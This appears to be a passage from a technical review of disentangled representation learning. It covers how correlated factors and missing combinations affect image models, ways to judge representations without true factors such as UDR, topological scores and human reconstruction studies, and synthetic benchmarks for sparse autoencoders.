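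This is strong evidence that correlation alone doesn't have to prevent disentanglement. But the pairs can be hard to obtain. Researchers can film a robot arm as one joint moves, but they can't photograph the same adult with longer feet. Träuble and colleagues make a similar point about sensitive attributes such as sex and race, which researchers may be unable to change while keeping everything else about a person the same.

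Roth and colleagues designed a method for unlabelled images without such pairs. It replaces the assumption of independence with a weaker one, that any two values of different factors can occur together, even if they rarely do. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. The method considers two latents at a time. It lists every combination of the values they take in a batch of images, finds the combination furthest from the code of any actual image, and trains the encoder to reduce this distance:

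$$\max_{u \,\in\, Z_i \times Z_j}\ \min_{z \in Z}\ \big\|u - (z_i, z_j)\big\|.$$

Here $Z$ is the set of codes in the batch, and $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are the values of latents $i$ and $j$. If two factors fill a square with sides of length 1, the correct code also fills a square and the distance is 0, however unevenly the images are spread. A code rotated by 45 degrees fills a diamond, and the corners of the square around it are 0.5 away from the nearest point in the diamond. The method, Hausdorff Factorized Support (HFS), is named after this distance. The table shows the median DCI, in per cent, with and without HFS.

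| Data and method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, beta-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Shapes3D, with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| dSprites, beta-VAE | 32.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | – | 11.4 |
| dSprites, with HFS | 49.9 | 19.7 | 17.3 | – | 15.8 |
| MPI3D, beta-VAE | 25.6 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
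| MPI3D, with HFS | 32.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

HFS helped in every column, but with three correlated pairs of factors, the Shapes3D models that used it still scored well below an ordinary beta-VAE trained without correlation. Roth and colleagues also tuned the settings for these comparisons, presumably by the DCI score, which a user could not compute without the true factors.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports much more stable results on Shapes3D with the same kinds of correlation. Its method mixes the latents of different images according to rules chosen in advance and trains the model so that the mixed latents produce valid images. It therefore has no penalty that correlated factors would trigger. DCI was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. This stability is encouraging, although each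 figure averages only three seeds and someone has to choose mixing rules that suit the factors.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that minimising the mutual information between parts of a representation can fail when factors are correlated, even if every factor has a label. If size and colour are correlated, accurate latents for them must be correlated too, and making them independent requires discarding correct information. The paper proposes conditional independence instead, so that among images with the same true size, the latent for size carries no information about the latent for colour.

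### Missing combinations

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores need images in which one factor is fixed and the others vary at random. A synthetic data set can supply these on request. With photographs, the evaluator has to search the collection for them, but two photographs rarely share the exact value of a continuous factor such as head angle, and some of the required images may not exist.

Using whatever images are available changes the score. Suppose a perfect code has one latent for baldness and one for bangs, and the data contain equal numbers of bald people, people with bangs and people with neither. To compute the FactorVAE score, the evaluator fixes one attribute and looks for the latent that varies least. If everyone in the batch is bald, nobody has bangs, so both latents are constant and the evaluator has to guess which attribute was fixed. The same happens if everyone has bangs. If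 the evaluator fixes each value as often as it occurs, a third of the batches are ambiguous, and the perfect code scores about 83% instead of 100%. The BetaVAE score is less affected in this example because it averages over pairs with different fixed values, but it also fails if one factor completely determines another. MIG and DCI are easier to compute because they need only a labelled sample, but correlated factors can still distort them.

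There is less agreement about how missing combinations affect the representation itself. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the most extreme combinations of size and viewing angle were so rare that Träuble and colleagues treat their probability as zero. Their best Shapes3D model could still reconstruct images with these combinations. In its two entangled latents, the new images fell where they would if the grid of familiar sizes and angles were extended in straight lines. Four other models, trained with object colour as one of the correlated factors, behaved similarly. A model can therefore handle unseen combinations even if it has not separated the factors.

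Other studies are less optimistic. In a 2021 study, Montero and colleagues removed combinations of values from the training data to test whether models could combine familiar values in new ways. According to Roth and colleagues, this study and another by Montero and colleagues in 2022 found that unsupervised methods that assume independence failed to disentangle the factors, and the 2022 study also raised doubts about whether disentanglement helps with new combinations at all. Träuble and colleagues looked at a few of their best models, so their results show that such generalisation is possible but don't establish that it is typical.

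Weak supervision can also help when some combinations of factors are impossible. Some of Dittadi and colleagues' models of the robot finger were highly disentangled, although about half of the combinations were physically impossible. HFS could make the problem worse because it penalises a code that leaves a combination empty, as the correct code would if no bald person has bangs.

### From factors to images

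In most synthetic datasets, the same factors always produce the same image. Gamella and colleagues test this simplification separately by comparing the real light tunnel with its noise-free simulator. A method that works on the simulated images but fails on the real ones must be sensitive to some difference between them. If it fails on both, the real data cannot fully explain the failure.

The tunnel is simple, but two of its factors, the angles of the polarising filters, are hard to read from an image. The light that passes through both filters depends on $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their angles, so angles of 10 and 40 degrees let through the same amount of light as angles of 50 and 80. Only reflections off the filters' frames, which form a ring near the edge of the image, reveal the individual angles. The lamp also flickers about 2,000 times a second,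 and the camera adds noise. The relative strength of the flicker and the camera noise depends on the filter angles, so this noise cannot simply be added to a clean image.

Contrastive CRL was the only method with a large gap between real and simulated images. Gamella and colleagues also checked its graph of the factors, which has an arrow for each influence of one factor on another. The method misplaced one arrow in every run on simulated images and nearly four on average on real images. They tried 54 combinations of settings on the real images, and none raised the average correlation with the true factors above 0.36, far below the result in simulation.

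Their explanation, noise, is plausible because the method has to detect small changes in the distribution of the factors. However, the simulator is a small neural network that changes the noise and also smooths out some of the fine detail in the ring of reflections. This smoothing may also make the simulated images easier to decode. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would help to separate these explanations.

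The multiview method's failure on the filter angles looks different, because the likely problem is the method's own training. The method compares two kinds of measurement of the same scene and is meant to keep only the factors that affect both. Images and readings from an angle sensor share one filter angle, which the sensor measures almost directly. The sensor encoder learned this angle, but the image encoder did not. When trained with labels, the same image encoder predicted the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.993, so the network was able to extract them.

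The method recovered the colours by comparing images with light-sensor readings, but correlations between the factors made it hard to tell whether it had discarded the filter angles, as it was supposed to. Its representation of the colours predicted the second filter angle with an $R^2$ of about 0.6. However, Gamella and colleagues had made the factors influence one another, so even a representation of the colours alone would have predicted the angle to some extent. They therefore judged the method only by whether it recovered the shared factors.

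CITRIS captured some of the factors, but in latents that it had not assigned to them. The highest $R^2$ for predicting a factor from such latents was 0.62 on real data and 0.64 on simulated data. In the original experiments, its developers used the true factors to choose among versions of the model during training. Gamella and colleagues omitted this step because they considered it unrealistic, though their checks did not suggest that it would have improved the result.

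The methods also depended on details that should not matter under their theory. For example, contrastive CRL failed in early trials when the random influences on the factors did not average to zero.

After discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the developers of the multiview method, and others, Gamella and colleagues corrected their paper. They clarified that different inputs to the tunnel do produce different images, and fixed an error about the $R^2$ score. The published abstract describes the tunnel as a system where the methods "are expected to work" and reports that all of them fail to recover the factors. The revised abstract says that they fail to do so consistently. The measured results still support the same conclusion. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reused the tunnel's data to predict how the red light affects a sensor reading, which does not test whether a method can recover hidden factors.

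Newer theory often keeps the same simplification. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, separate the factors by which observed variables, such as pixels, each one affects. A latent that mixes two factors by rotation affects every variable that either factor affects, so the correct code has the fewest connections between latents and variables. The method nearly reached the maximum score on a version of Shapes3D with Gaussian factors. Its guarantee assumes independent Gaussian factors and noise-free observations, and Zheng and colleagues say the work's clearest limitation is its reliance on simulated and rendered data.

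### How strong the evidence is

The strongest case is against assuming that the factors are independent. It rests on a proof, thousands of trained models and a clear mechanism, although the experiments used small synthetic images and mostly simple linear correlations. Language-model features are also correlated, so the problem extends beyond images. Missing combinations of factors certainly affect the scores because of how the scores work, but their effect on what a model learns seems to depend on the method and the kind of supervision. Image noise probably caused one method to fail on one apparatus.

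Other simplifications are suspected to matter but have not yet been shown to. Real data have many more factors than these sets, including unlabelled ones, and the factors influence one another in ways that nobody designed. The light tunnel cannot test the effect of undesigned influences, because Gamella and colleagues chose the influences themselves. Real data also lack all these simplifications at once, and a remedy for the loss of one may depend on another still holding, as HFS depends on having every pair of values.

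## How can an image representation be judged without true factors?

To score their 14,400 models, Locatello and colleagues could choose any factor values and get a matching image, as many times as they needed. Someone with only a collection of photographs can't do this. The impossibility theorem also means that the photographs alone can't determine which representation is right. Every way of judging a representation without its true factors therefore relies on an extra assumption, which may be false.

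### Agreement between training runs

A researcher can train the same model several times with different random seeds and check whether the runs learn the same latents, as some researchers now do with sparse autoencoders. Duan, Matthey and colleagues turned this check into a score called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. The score assumes that disentangled representations from different runs will resemble each other more than entangled ones do.

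The first half of this claim relies on the VAE's bias towards latents that change the image in orthogonal directions. The decoder then behaves like principal component analysis near any given image, separating directions by how much they change the pixels. Moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size should get separate latents in every run, up to order and sign. The second half has weaker support, mainly from experiments in which networks trained on the same task with different seeds developed different internal representations.

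UDR has four steps.

1. Train a model with several settings, and with several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with $P$ others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure the similarity $R(a,b)$ between every latent $a$ of one model and every latent $b$ of the other over the same images, and combine these values into one score. The similarity is either the absolute rank correlation or the absolute weight in a Lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero.
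4. Take the median of the model's $P$ scores.

The score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{UDR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i + d_j}\left[\sum_{b} I(b)\,\frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_{a} I(a)\,\frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right].$$

Here $I$ is 1 if a latent is informative, meaning that its distribution differs from the prior by more than a small threshold, and 0 if the model doesn't use the latent. The two models have $d_i$ and $d_j$ informative latents. Each fraction is a latent's similarity to its best match, multiplied by that match's share of the latent's total similarity, so it is high only if the latent has one strong match in the other model and no others.

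Suppose two models each have one latent for position and one for size. All four fractions are 1, and so is the UDR. If the second model's latents are rotated by 45 degrees, each has a correlation of about 0.7 with both latents of the first model. Each fraction is then $0.7^2/1.4 = 0.35$, and the UDR is 0.35. But if both models' latents are rotated by 45 degrees, they match again and the UDR is 1, although both models have a MIG of 0. A high UDR is therefore evidence of disentanglement only if entangled models disagree with each other.

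Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, covering six methods with six settings each, 50 seeds per setting and three data sets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, they compared its rankings with those of the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. This is a good result, because the four label-based scores had an average correlation of only 0.67 with one another. The correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the method, the data set and the version of UDR. Even with five comparisons per model, UDR had a correlation of 0.51 with the BetaVAE score on dSprites, compared with 0.61 for 45 comparisons.

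The other 1,800 models were trained on Cars3D, whose labels Duan and colleagues considered too poor for the usual scores. They inspected latent traversals instead and found that a highly ranked model looked disentangled and a low-ranked one did not. They also report good rankings on CelebA and ImageNet, but neither has a complete list of factors to check the rankings against. So all the numerical evidence comes from 3,600 models trained on two synthetic data sets with independent factors.

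The method may work there because the factors are independent. When position and size are correlated, Träuble and colleagues' proof implies that the data favour one particular rotated code over the true factors. Models trained from different seeds would then tend to learn the same entangled code, and UDR would give them high scores because their codes match. Duan and colleagues did not test correlated factors.

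A more familiar problem is that UDR doesn't penalise models that all learn the same few factors and ignore the rest. Duan and colleagues warn that such models often score higher than more complete ones. Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, found that this can be serious when UDR is used to guide training. They trained a population of models, repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best, and varied the settings of the copies. The population settled on models that separated only the factors with the largest effect on the image. One example had a UDR of 0.899, a MIG of 0.198 and a DCI score of 0.210.

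Estermann and colleagues used this behaviour by treating the latents that the models agreed on as labels. They kept only the images in which those latents hardly varied, and trained again on those images. On dSprites they found the two positions in the first round, size in the second, and rotation and shape in the third. They then trained a final model with the labels from all the rounds. Its MIG and DCI came close to those of a model trained with true labels, although on dSprites both models kept only size and the two positions. On CelebA they also found latents that seemed to follow skin colour, head rotation and baldness, but the evidence was again visual.

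UDR also gives a low score to a single good model in a group of bad ones, because the good model's representation matches none of the others. However, UDR does not depend on a chosen list of factors. If all the runs encode colour as hue and saturation, their representations match just as well as if they had all used red, green and blue.

*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2022) compares how models train instead of their finished latents. The method records how the decoder's internal units respond to a fixed set of images after each pass through the data, and scores a setting by how similar these records are across seeds. For beta-VAEs on dSprites, the score's rank correlation with MIG was 0.60 with five seeds per setting and 0.69 with 25. This is slightly better than UDR's average, but the score applies to settings,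 not individual models, and the result comes from one synthetic data set. The method also shares UDR's main assumption, that good runs resemble one another.

### The training loss as a guide

It would be convenient if the loss showed how disentangled a model was, since every training run produces one. Researchers usually report it as the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which for a VAE is the negative of the loss with $\beta = 1$. A high ELBO means the model reconstructs the images well from latents whose distribution stays close to the prior.

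In Dittadi and colleagues' experiment with the robot finger, a higher ELBO and a lower reconstruction error both correlated strongly with higher DCI and MIG among the models trained on pairs of images. Someone could therefore have picked out the disentangled models without labels. An earlier study of weak supervision found the same on simpler data.

Without pairs, there is little reason to expect this. Rotating the latents for position and size by 45 degrees does not affect how well they fit the prior, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so the reconstruction error stays the same too. If the encoder is equally uncertain about both latents, the ELBO is therefore identical for the two codes. (If it isn't, the VAE has the slight preference for orthogonal latents on which UDR relies.)

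Training on pairs breaks this tie. Dittadi and colleagues' method estimates which latents the two images share and averages those latents over the pair before decoding. Suppose the object moves by one unit and keeps its size, so its position and size go from $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$. In the correct code, averaging the size latent changes nothing. In the rotated code, both latents change, from $(2.12, -0.71)$ to $(2.83, -1.41)$. If the method averages the second latent, the decoder receives $(2.12, -1.06)$ and $(2.83, -1.06)$, which correspond to positions and sizes of $(2.25, 0.75)$ and $(2.75, 1.25)$. Both reconstructions then have the wrong position and size, so the reconstruction error rises. A low loss now means that the model has separated the factors that changed from those that stayed the same.

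How well the loss works as a guide thus depends on the pairs. If the lighting changes in every pair where the position changes, a model that puts both into one latent reconstructs the pairs perfectly. A larger network can also lower the reconstruction error without separating the factors any better, so comparisons are safest between models of the same architecture. Dittadi and colleagues trained all their models on rendered images, where they could guarantee that exactly one factor changed.

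### Holes and overlapping pixels

Other scores are based on the images that a trained decoder produces when its latents are changed. *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology* (Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues, 2020) uses topology, the study of properties that stay the same when a shape is stretched or bent, such as its number of holes.

Their example is a cylinder, where an angle and a height describe each point. Fixing the angle and varying the height gives a line, which has no hole, while fixing the height at any value and varying the angle gives a circle, which has one. But if a latent controls the height and, beyond a certain point, the angle as well, fixing it at different values gives shapes with different numbers of holes. This is a sign that the latent is entangled.

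To apply this to images, Zhou and colleagues fix one latent, draw random values for the others and decode the results. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector, which is treated as a point. The evaluator connects points that lie within a certain distance of one another, gradually increases the distance, and records how long each hole lasts before it closes. Averaging these records over several values of the fixed latent gives that latent's profile. The method then groups latents with similar profiles. The score $\mu$ is the similarity within the groups minus the similarity between them. Without the subtraction, a model in which every latent did the same thing would get an excellent score.

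The method assumes that at least some factors differ in topology. An ellipsoid violates this assumption, because fixing any one of its three axes leaves an ellipse, so a perfectly disentangled model of such data would get a low score. Zhou and colleagues think such complete symmetry is unlikely in complex data. That is plausible, but two factors can easily share a topology even if others differ.

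They found that $\mu$ ranked most methods in the same order as published MIG values on dSprites. They also computed $\mu$ on CelebA, along with a second version that compares the decoder's images with labelled real ones. The table shows averages over five runs for the seven methods they tested on both data sets. InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR are generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

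| Method | dSprites, without labels | dSprites, with labels | CelebA, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE with a rising information limit | 23.53 | 3.55 | 4.73 |
| beta-TCVAE | 14.92 | −0.79 | 10.66 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 9.73 | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| FactorVAE | 8.66 | 0.35 | 8.53 |
| InfoGAN | 7.42 | 0.16 | 1.11 |
| Ordinary VAE | 7.05 | 1.54 | 6.98 |
| beta-VAE | 6.53 | 1.81 | 15.10 |

The beta-VAE comes last on dSprites and first on CelebA. Over all seven methods, the rank correlation between the two label-free columns is −0.32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a method's performance depends on the data set, which may be right, but noise in the score could explain much of the reversal. The results vary a lot between runs, and the two versions of the score give different rankings even on dSprites, where their rank correlation is 0.14. With only seven methods, neither correlation is reliably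 different from zero. In either case, a method's $\mu$ on dSprites would not have helped someone choose a method for faces.

A more recent score has a simpler basis. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, vary each latent in turn and measure how much every output feature changes, where a feature is a pixel or a column of a table. They train the model several times, match the latents across runs and average the results. This gives a table $A$, in which $A_{ki}$ is the effect of latent $k$ on feature $i$. Their latent space separation index is

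$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \big|\,|A_{ki}| - |A_{ji}|\,\big|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \big(|A_{ki}| + |A_{ji}|\big)}.$$

The fraction is 1 if no two latents affect the same feature and 0 if all latents affect every feature equally. The factor $c_1$ lowers the score if the latents leave many features unaffected, and $c_2$ lowers it if a few latents account for most of the effect on the features.

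Lang and colleagues used seven data sets, including measurements of white wine, football statistics, gene activity in tumours, handwritten digits and CelebA. The index agreed well with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on the two simulated tables, which had known factors. This check was impossible on the five real sets because their factors were unknown. They describe the index as a proxy for separation, so a good score does not show that the latents match the true factors.

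Requiring each latent to affect its own columns makes some sense for a table, but the same requirement seems wrong for images. An object's colour and position affect largely the same pixels, so a perfect code for the two could get a low score. A model with one latent for the top half of the image and another for the bottom half would score close to 1, although neither latent corresponds to a property of the object.

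### A small number of labels

Newer evaluation tools still use labels where they can. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for examining representations, reports DCI, MIG and SAP, all of which need known factors. It can test without labels whether the representation forms clusters, but clusters are not the same as separate factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) describes a procedure that automatically matches groups of latents to named factors in sequences such as video. The procedure learns this matching from labels, however, and one version may do worse when the labels are noisy.

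In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how many labels are enough to compare models. They trained 23,040 models without labels on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, scored each model on 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and compared the resulting rankings with those from 10,000 images. With 100 labelled images, which is about 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D, MIG and DCI generally ranked the models much as the 10,000-image test did. SAP was less reliable because it trains a classifier for every factor, including the 183 types of car in Cars3D. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores could not be used here because they need new images with chosen factor values.

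This is compatible with the earlier finding that scores from 100 examples are hard to repeat. A noisy score can still separate good models from bad ones if the models differ enough, as runs with different seeds and settings do.

Locatello and colleagues then made the labels worse in three ways. Rounding every factor to at most five values did no harm and even helped SAP. Giving each label a 10% chance of being random made the rankings only slightly worse. Labelling just two randomly chosen factors did the most damage, though the correlation with the full scores stayed high. The researchers recommend labelling many factors roughly over a few precisely.

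They also tried using the labels in training, keeping a tenth of them to choose the model. With 100 accurate labels, models trained this way did better in 70.5% of trials. The figure was 64.8% with rounded labels and 67.5% with noisy ones, but 50.0% when two factors had labels, which is no advantage.

This is the most practical approach so far for anyone who can collect labels, because labelling 100 images takes only an afternoon. But the errors that Locatello and colleagues simulated were less harmful than real ones. Random errors affect all models about equally. The annotators of CelebA made errors of judgement, and if they tended to see pointy noses in photographs taken from the side, their labels would favour a model that confused the shape of the nose with the angle of the head. The two labelled factors also came from a complete list of independent factors, where each is representative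 of the rest. With photographs, people label what they can easily name, and a model that separates glasses from hats may not separate lighting from skin colour.

*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* shows how to evaluate a representation with labels for one factor at a time. The evaluator trains a small probe to predict that factor, edits the images to change some other property, and measures how much the probe's accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the representation mixes the factor with the edited property. This works on photographs, but only for properties that an edit can change cleanly. The paper also points out that some natural factors, such as a dog's breed and colour, cannot vary independently, so it is hard to say how much a representation should separate them.

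### Asking people to use the latents

When a representation is meant to be understandable, researchers can test whether people understand it. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed a task for this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. The participant sees two images from the same model and a slider for each latent. Moving a slider immediately changes the first image, which the participant tries to match to the second. The assumption is that people who understand what the sliders do will finish more often and more quickly.

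They first tried the task on dSprites and on Sinelines, a synthetic set of curves that combine a straight line and a sine wave. Both sets have five factors. The models were an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders were the true factors. Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 15 people for each combination of data set and task. Participants had to reach 90% agreement between the images, and could skip a question after 30 seconds.

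The experiment on real data used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 105 more participants. Each participant saw a single model and had to reach 75% agreement. One model, a semi-supervised beta-TCVAE, had learned from digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit. The table shows the results for models with five latents.

| Data set | Model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
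| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | – | 38% |
| MNIST | VAE | – | – | 40% |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| MNIST | beta-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
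| MNIST | Semi-supervised beta-TCVAE | – | – | 73% |

On the synthetic sets, the models ranked in the same order whether judged by people or by scores. But the VAEs had a MIG of only 0.09 and 0.15, much closer to the autoencoders' scores than to those of the true factors, even though participants using the VAEs solved more than half of the questions. MIG seems to undervalue models that people can partly understand. One participant noticed that two of the dSprites VAE's sliders were "moving the object in the diagonal way". This confused them, but they could still describe what the sliders did, whereas perfect diagonals add nothing to a MIG computed for horizontal and vertical position.

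Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. The evidence is clearest for the semi-supervised model. Participants using it stayed much closer to the target image than those using the autoencoder ($p < 0.0001$). But that model had labels, so the unsupervised beta-TCVAE is a fairer test of transfer. It beat the autoencoder by 24 points ($p \approx 0.01$), which is suggestive but far from the threshold of 0.00011 that Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 statistical tests. The VAE's lead over the autoencoder shrank from 36 points on dSprites and 29 on Sinelines to two on MNIST.

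People might also solve the task without understanding the sliders, by moving each one until the agreement stops rising. To check, Ross and colleagues asked ten students to think aloud while they worked on MNIST. With the autoencoder, the students fell back on this strategy and found it slow. With the semi-supervised model, they planned their moves and often gave the same slider similar names, such as "rotation" and "skew". A model that can produce only a few kinds of image might still be easier for someone who moves the sliders at random. This could have helped the beta-TCVAE, which reconstructs digits worse than the autoencoder. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because the semi-supervised model reconstructs digits better than the beta-TCVAE and still did better in the test.

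The results depend heavily on the design of the task. Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which participants looked at examples and guessed whether one latent was low, medium or high. In one version on Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Participants had matched pictures by appearance, without trying to work out what the latent meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge this way, because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as one that hasn't moved. Researchers often rely on latent traversals when they have no labels, and these present the latents in much the same way as this failed task.

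Interactive reconstruction needs no list of factors, and it measures human understanding more directly than the other methods. But it needs a decoder that can produce the resulting image, and participants would struggle with a hundred sliders. Someone also has to decide when two images count as the same, and eight of the ten students said the agreement percentage did not match their own sense of similarity. MNIST is real data, but its small pictures of single digits have none of the background and lighting that make photographs difficult.

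### Success on a later task

Many users want a representation for a particular purpose and can test whether it serves that purpose. Duan and colleagues did this for two tasks. The rank correlation between UDR and the fairness of a classifier averaged 0.8, compared with 0.72 for label-based scores in an earlier study. UDR's correlation with how quickly an artificial agent learned a clustering task was 0.56. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the best-ranked model than with the worst-ranked.

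These results are a reason to use UDR for such tasks, but success on a task doesn't show that people can interpret the latents. In the earlier code, one latent is an object's colour and the other is whether its colour equals its size. A neural network can easily work out the exact size from both latents, and a decision tree can do so with only three splits, even though neither latent represents size.

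Ross and colleagues chose not to validate their test with a later task, because performance on one is not explicitly connected to understanding. They add that researchers seldom have access to the task users care about. Researchers therefore substitute another task, and the experiment then shows only that one proxy predicts another.

A later task can favour the less interpretable representation. In Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues' work on plankton, a classifier was more accurate with DINO's 768 features than with ten latents intended to be interpretable. DINO's features are the better choice for a biologist who only wants to count species, but a poor one for a biologist who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the organism's size or the colour of the water.

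## What do artificial activations show about sparse autoencoders?

Researchers can make artificial activations by adding together a few directions from a list they chose, then check whether a sparse autoencoder finds those directions. As with dSprites for image models, the true factors are known, but the results may not carry over to real data.

### The first planted features

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. In the same year Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried to undo this crowding, in an interim report for the AI safety company Conjecture. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then trained a simple sparse autoencoder on sums of these directions. For each planted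 direction $d_i$ they found the most similar learned direction $w_j$ and averaged the similarities over all $N$ features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(d_i, w_j).$$

With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder recovered the planted features almost completely, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might learn the wrong directions and still reconstruct the data well.

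They couldn't compute this score for a real language model, so they used the artificial data to look for signs of success that need no ground truth. They counted "dead" latents, which never activate, and measured how the loss changed with the penalty. They also checked whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions, on the assumption that dictionaries are unlikely to agree unless they are correct. The UDR score for image models relies on much the same idea. On the artificial data, these signs pointed to roughly the right dictionary size and penalty.

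The results were quite different on a small six-layer language model. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents in most layers, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained different directions. The report from Conjecture lists several possible causes, including dictionaries that were too small, too little training, noise, and a lack of consistent directions to find. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected too little training. We can therefore conclude little about language models from the mismatch, because an ordinary training problem could produce the same plots as an absence of features.

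Penalising the size of the latents also makes them too small. In an example from a reader of the report, an autoencoder has to reproduce the number 2 and its loss for the answer $x$ is $(2-x)^2 + x$, so the best answer is 1.5. Many later designs limit the number of active latents instead.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because earlier artificial data sets were small and differed from paper to paper. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A program makes each activation in four steps.

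1. Draw a Gaussian number $g_i$ for every feature, with some correlation between features, and switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold $\tau_i$. For example, a threshold of 1.64 switches a feature on in 5% of examples.
2. Give each active feature a random strength, usually around 4 or 5.
3. Apply a hierarchy. "Golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and two children of the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", can't both be active. A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger.
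4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results.

Before the hierarchy applies, the strength of feature $i$ is

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \max(0,\ \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i), \qquad z_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g_i > \tau_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ set the feature's typical strength and its variability, and $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise. With the strengths adjusted for the hierarchy, the activation is the weighted sum $a = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$.

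The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root. Every feature above the bottom level has four children, which gives 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features in total. Their target frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of examples, and about 34 features are active at once. The feature directions are nearly random, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages 0.15.

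The designs in this and later experiments differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active.

| Design | How it chooses the active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | a penalty on the total size of the latents |
| TopK | the $k$ largest latents for each input |
| BatchTopK | the largest latents in a whole batch, $k$ per input on average |
| JumpReLU | a learned threshold for each latent |
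| Matryoshka | usually as in BatchTopK, but the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on must each reconstruct the input alone |
| Matching pursuit | one latent at a time, subtracting its contribution before choosing the next |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested all of these except plain TopK. They gave each autoencoder only 4,096 latents, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any dictionary trained on it. They trained each one on 200 million activations, used five seeds for each setting, and varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45.

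The benchmark has two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is, despite its name, an average of cosine similarities. It pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the similarity across pairs. F1 measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to it in direction. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. If a feature and its latent are each active in 1,000 examples, and both are active together in 880, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.88.

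Matryoshka autoencoders reached about the best average F1 of any design. Logistic-regression probes, trained with labels to detect the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. Like a latent in most of these designs, such a probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. An autoencoder could therefore have detected these features about as well if training had found the right weights.

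The dictionary's small size also explains part of the shortfall in MCC. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) reports an MCC of 0.78 for the best design, but a decoder with 4,096 latents reached only about 0.87 even when it was given the true strengths of its features. Most features have no latent of their own in a dictionary this small, and the decoder can lower its error by tilting its directions towards missing features that often occur with the ones it has.

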